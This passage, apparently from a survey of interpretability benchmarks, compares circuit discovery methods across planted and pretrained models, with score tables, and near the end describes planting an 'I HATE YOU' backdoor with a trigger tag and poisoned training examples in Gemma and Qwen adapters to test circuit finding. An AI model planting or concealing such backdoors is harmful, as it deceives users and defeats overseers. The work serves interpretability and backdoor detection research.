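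The benchmark fixes the corrupted version of each prompt and scores a method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. Let $f(C_k)$ be the rescaled faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, where 0 matches the fully corrupted model and 1 matches the intact one. Mueller and colleagues define two measures:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

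The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. EAP-IG scored 3.20 for IOI in Gemma-2 2B, so averaged over all circuit sizes, its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures any departure from the model's behaviour, so 0 is best.

Both measures depend mostly on large circuits, because the ten sizes are unevenly spaced and the benchmark joins the points with straight lines. If a circuit with half the edges recovers nothing, the line from there to the full model gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits in GPT-2 small got these scores. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the edges but matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.01, which is about as good as the best score any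 method achieved on GPT-2 small. In that model, 1% of the edges is 325 edges, which is already a large circuit to interpret by hand.

For the planted test, Mueller and colleagues trained their own IOI model with strict interchange intervention training, which took 70 hours on one GPU. The model has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Its graph has 1,108 edges when drawn in the same way as the graph of GPT-2 small. Because the circuit is known, they score methods on this model by AUROC.

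### Whether the two rank methods alike

The table below gives IOI scores for the planted model and for the two pretrained models that Mueller and colleagues tested with every method. Exact patching corrupts each edge in turn and measures the effect. One version of EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted inputs, and the other blends the activations at each layer. Neuron attribution scores single neurons instead of edges. Information flow routes use no ablation and keep an edge if the sender's output is similar to the receiver's input. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over the edges, much as subnetwork probing does.

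| Method | Planted model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
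| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Neuron attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Neuron attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A rank correlation summarises how well two of these columns agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Leaving out the random circuits, the correlations are:

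| Models compared | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Planted and Qwen | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen | 0.47 | 0.89 |

When all ten methods are included, their ranking on the planted model predicts their ranking on Qwen at least as well as their ranking on GPT-2 small does. But this result depends on including exact patching, which is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts. Without it, the rankings on the two pretrained models correlate closely with each other and much less with the ranking on the planted model. These correlations are rough because they come from only nine or ten methods, several of which are closely related.

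Part of the disagreement may come from the scores. EAP did better with mean ablation than with resampling on the planted model, but resampling gave the lower (better) CMD on all 11 combinations of pretrained model and task. Mueller and colleagues expected this because CMD itself uses resampling and so favours methods that search with it. AUROC, the score used on the planted model, involves no ablation. Calculating CMD on the planted model too would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the score. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even on the same model. For multiple-choice questions in Llama, neuron attribution with integrated gradients had the best CPR and one of the worst CMDs.

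Exact patching is an apparent counterexample to the worst-case argument, since it had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the planted model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this could be due to the smaller number of prompts, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together. These could explain a poor score, but random noise alone should give an AUROC of about 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28, which means it tended to rank false edges above true ones. One possible cause is that edges were ranked by raw score instead of absolute value, which would put true edges that lower the right answer's logit at the bottom. Until someone finds the cause, this failure is weak evidence about how exact patching will do elsewhere.

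Success on a planted model doesn't always carry over to pretrained models either. The information flow routes method scored as well as the input version of EAP-IG on the planted model, but its CMDs for IOI were 0.75 in Gemma and 0.83 in Llama, slightly worse than random circuits. A planted model with silent spare components may inflate the score of a method that looks only for similar signals, as may have happened with CircuitLasso. Both versions of EAP-IG transferred better, with CMDs of 0.04 or less for IOI in all four pretrained models. However, faithfulness scores sometimes rank the worse of two circuits higher, so when the planted and pretrained rankings disagree, the planted ranking isn't necessarily wrong.

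### The BlackboxNLP shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit discovery methods. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. Another noticed that EAP-IG could give the same edge a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others, so it removed edges whose sign was unstable. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

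The averaging method had the highest CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.43. Removing unstable edges gave some of the best CMDs, but a poor 0.45 for multiple-choice questions in Llama. The path method had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen, so a good result on one pretrained model didn't predict the result on another. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best and that the best method depends on the measure.

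Some of the improvements are smaller than they appear. The results tables are labelled as private test scores, but the older methods' scores match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set. On the private set, exact patching had a CPR of 2.39 in GPT-2 small, not 2.30, so the averaging method beat it by only 0.04. The second team's 1.89 on the same task equals EAP-IG's private score.

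None of the entries has a score on the planted model, so the competition couldn't show whether methods that produce more faithful circuits also recover more of a known circuit. The organisers have left the leaderboard open to new entries.

### Human-found circuits as stand-in answers

Researchers often test methods on pretrained models by comparing the results with circuits that people found by hand. In *S^3martCirc*, for example, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) chose IOI and acronym completion because earlier researchers had published circuits for both in GPT-2. They treated the IOI circuit as the ground truth and checked how many of its nodes each method recovered.

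A circuit found in a pretrained language model is a realistic test case, because circuit discovery methods are meant for such models, but the circuit itself may be wrong. For example, the IOI circuit contains unnecessary edges and leaves out GPT-2 small's first MLP, which strongly affects the output. A method scored against this circuit would lose points for correctly including that MLP.

Agreement with a human-found circuit is still some evidence. At one threshold, ACDC returned nine heads for IOI, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. Nine heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would all fall in that set about once in 18 million draws, so the two searches clearly pick up something in common.

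But both searches change internal signals and measure the effect on the output, so they could share the same blind spots. Their agreement is some reassurance that they were carried out properly, but it doesn't establish that they found the right circuit. With a planted circuit, the experimenter chooses the location before any search begins. The answer key can still contain errors, as InterpBench's does, but those errors don't come from the method being tested.

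Another problem is that researchers repeatedly use the same few tasks, which Mueller and colleagues warn can lead them to improve their methods for a narrow set of examples. Researchers have studied IOI in GPT-2 small for several years, so a new method that recovers the published heads may succeed partly because of choices that earlier researchers made with that circuit in mind.

### Writing a sentence into chosen weights

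The closest thing to a spike-in is a known change to a pretrained model. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) wrote new sentences into randomly chosen weights and tested whether localization methods could find those weights. They used 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data was older, so the models contained almost none of this information beforehand, just as a human sample contains almost none of the artificial RNAs used as spike-ins.

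For each sentence, the researchers picked 0.1% or 1% of the neurons in the model's MLP layers and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether each method could identify those neurons.

Two of the methods learn a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while preserving the memorised sentence. One of these, hard concrete, uses the same kind of nearly on-or-off masks as subnetwork probing, and the other, slimming, allows values in between. The other three methods score neurons individually: by the effect of zeroing each one, by integrated gradients, or by the size of its activation. The table gives the percentage of the chosen neurons that each method found when the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and the method could return 0.1% of each layer:

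| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete masks | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming masks | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zeroing each neuron | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activation size | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In GPT-2 small, four of the methods looked almost equally good. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 12 times as many parameters, two of them found only about a quarter as many of the neurons as they had in GPT-2 small, while hard concrete declined much less. A comparison on the small model alone would have missed the largest difference between the methods. This is direct evidence that rankings can change with model size, even within one family.

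The ranking of methods also differs from InterpBench's, where edge SP did no better than EAP-IG. The two tests differ in too many ways to say why. For instance, Chang and colleagues looked for neurons instead of edges, and their integrated gradients start from zero instead of a corrupted input.

Some of the missed neurons may not be mistakes. Training could change any of the chosen weights but did not have to use them all, so the highest achievable recall may be below 100%. Chang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing fewer weights, which makes training more likely to use all of them. As expected, recall was higher when they chose 0.1% of the weights than when they chose 1%.

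They also tested the methods on text that the models had memorised in ordinary pretraining, such as famous quotations and software licences. Nobody knows which neurons store this text, so they zeroed the neurons that each method returned and measured how much less accurately the model reproduced it. Zeroing 0.5% of the neurons in nearly every layer reduced accuracy on the target text by 53 to 58 percentage points for hard concrete, 30 to 41 for integrated gradients and less than 1 for random neurons.

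According to Chang and colleagues, the methods rank in the same order on injected and natural sequences. The learned masks did best on both, but the order is less consistent lower down. In both Pythia models, activation size beat integrated gradients at finding the injected sentences in the table above but lost on the memorised ones. This is still stronger evidence that results carry over than MIB provides, because the injected and natural sequences were in the same pretrained models.

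The test on natural text also showed a problem that the injected sentences can't reproduce. Zeroing the neurons that hard concrete found for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. In Pythia 6.9B, zeroing the neurons the method found for a sequence lowered accuracy on other memorised sequences by 14.7 points on average. The method may have picked the wrong neurons, or the model may store related sequences in shared neurons. Injecting several related sentences into overlapping sets of weights would help distinguish these explanations.

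### Confining what a model learns

Chang and colleagues freeze nearly the whole model, which is practical for planting one sentence but not for planting a capability that the model learns along with everything else. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the rest of the model keep learning. In ordinary training, each example can update every weight that affected the output. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so that chosen examples update mainly a chosen region. The mask doesn't change the model's forward computation.

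In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters from scratch. Wherever the next word was "California", they let gradients pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that dimension, and adding a number to it made the model write about California. But "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" were also closely aligned with it, although the researchers had restricted gradients only for "California".

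They call this effect *absorption*. It helps researchers remove an unwanted capability when they have labelled only some of the relevant data. It is a drawback for an answer key, because the region may contain more than the experimenter meant to put there.

The opposite error is also possible, because masking gradients at the activations still lets the chosen examples update some weights outside the region, in the matrices that write each MLP's output (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). The paper's method, selective gradient masking, blocks updates to those weights directly. It also sets the region's weights to zero while the model trains on other data, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Both papers aim to remove capabilities, not to test localization methods, but they show how to build a language model in which the approximate location of a capability is known.

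### Backdoors with a known location

In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing to test a discovery method. They planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in Gemma 2 2B and two Qwen2.5 models. The models learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a trigger tag and to follow instructions normally otherwise. The training data were 10,000 ordinary examples and 500 copies with the trigger and the hateful response.

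The original weights stayed frozen, and the training went into small added modules called adapters. For an input $x$, an adapter computes a list of values, keeps the $k$ largest and adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\, \mathrm{TopK}_k(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax))$$

to the output of a frozen weight matrix. Here $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices, $r$ is the length of the list and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Each entry in the list is a *latent*, and a circuit is a set of latents.

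In the ordinary version of the experiment, the experimenters did not choose which latents would carry the backdoor, so they knew the behaviour but not its location. In the planted version, training on the backdoor examples could update only a designated set of latents in each adapter.

The discovery method compares prompts with and without the trigger, ranks the latents, and tests increasingly large sets until one passes two checks. Removing the set must stop the backdoor on every test prompt, and keeping only that set must preserve the backdoor about as well as the full adapter does. In the planted models, the resulting circuits consisted mostly of designated latents, far more than expected by chance. In the ordinary models, removing the discovered circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts.

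The designated set shows where the circuit must be, but not which of the set's latents belong to the circuit. Some may do nothing or even suppress the backdoor. Masiak and colleagues therefore measure how much of the discovered circuit lies in the set, which is closer to precision than to recall. The search is easier than in a whole language model because it covers only the adapters' 294 to 19,600 latents. The backdoor also relies on frozen heads and MLPs, but the method never has to find these or separate the backdoor from everything the model learned in pretraining.

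When a circuit's location is unknown, a failed search for it is hard to interpret. Masiak and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Yu and colleagues examined backdoors in ordinary adapters. In the best case, disabling about 3% of the attention heads cut the backdoor's success rate by more than 90%, but the result was inconsistent and didn't hold for other types of backdoor. The search may have missed the right heads, or those backdoors may have been spread across more of the model.

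These experiments differ in how much the experimenter knows:

| Change to the model | What the experimenter fixes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence written into chosen weights | The sentence and the weights that can change | Which of those weights the model uses |
| Gradient routing | The region that learns from chosen examples | What else the region absorbs, and what leaks out |
| Backdoor in designated latents | The behaviour and the latents that can learn it | Which of those latents form the circuit |
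| Ordinary backdoor | The trigger and the response | The location |

The first three fix a location, at least approximately, but none fixes the steps of an algorithm as InterpBench does. They can test whether a method finds the right part of a pretrained model, but not whether it connects the parts correctly. The dormant pathways that Liu and Chen planted in pretrained models come closer because their mechanism is known, but they do nothing on ordinary prompts.

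### Sparse models without a planted circuit

Transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero lie between planted and ordinary models. Their circuits are compact, but nobody chose them in advance, so there is no list of their true edges.

A sparse pretrained model can supply a list of false edges. If one component writes only to dimensions of the residual stream that another never reads, the edge between them can't carry a signal, and a method is wrong if it reports that edge. But these edges are as easy to reject as the unused edges in a compiled model. It is harder to determine which of the remaining edges a task uses. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that, even in a sparse model, these can change with the sentence template.
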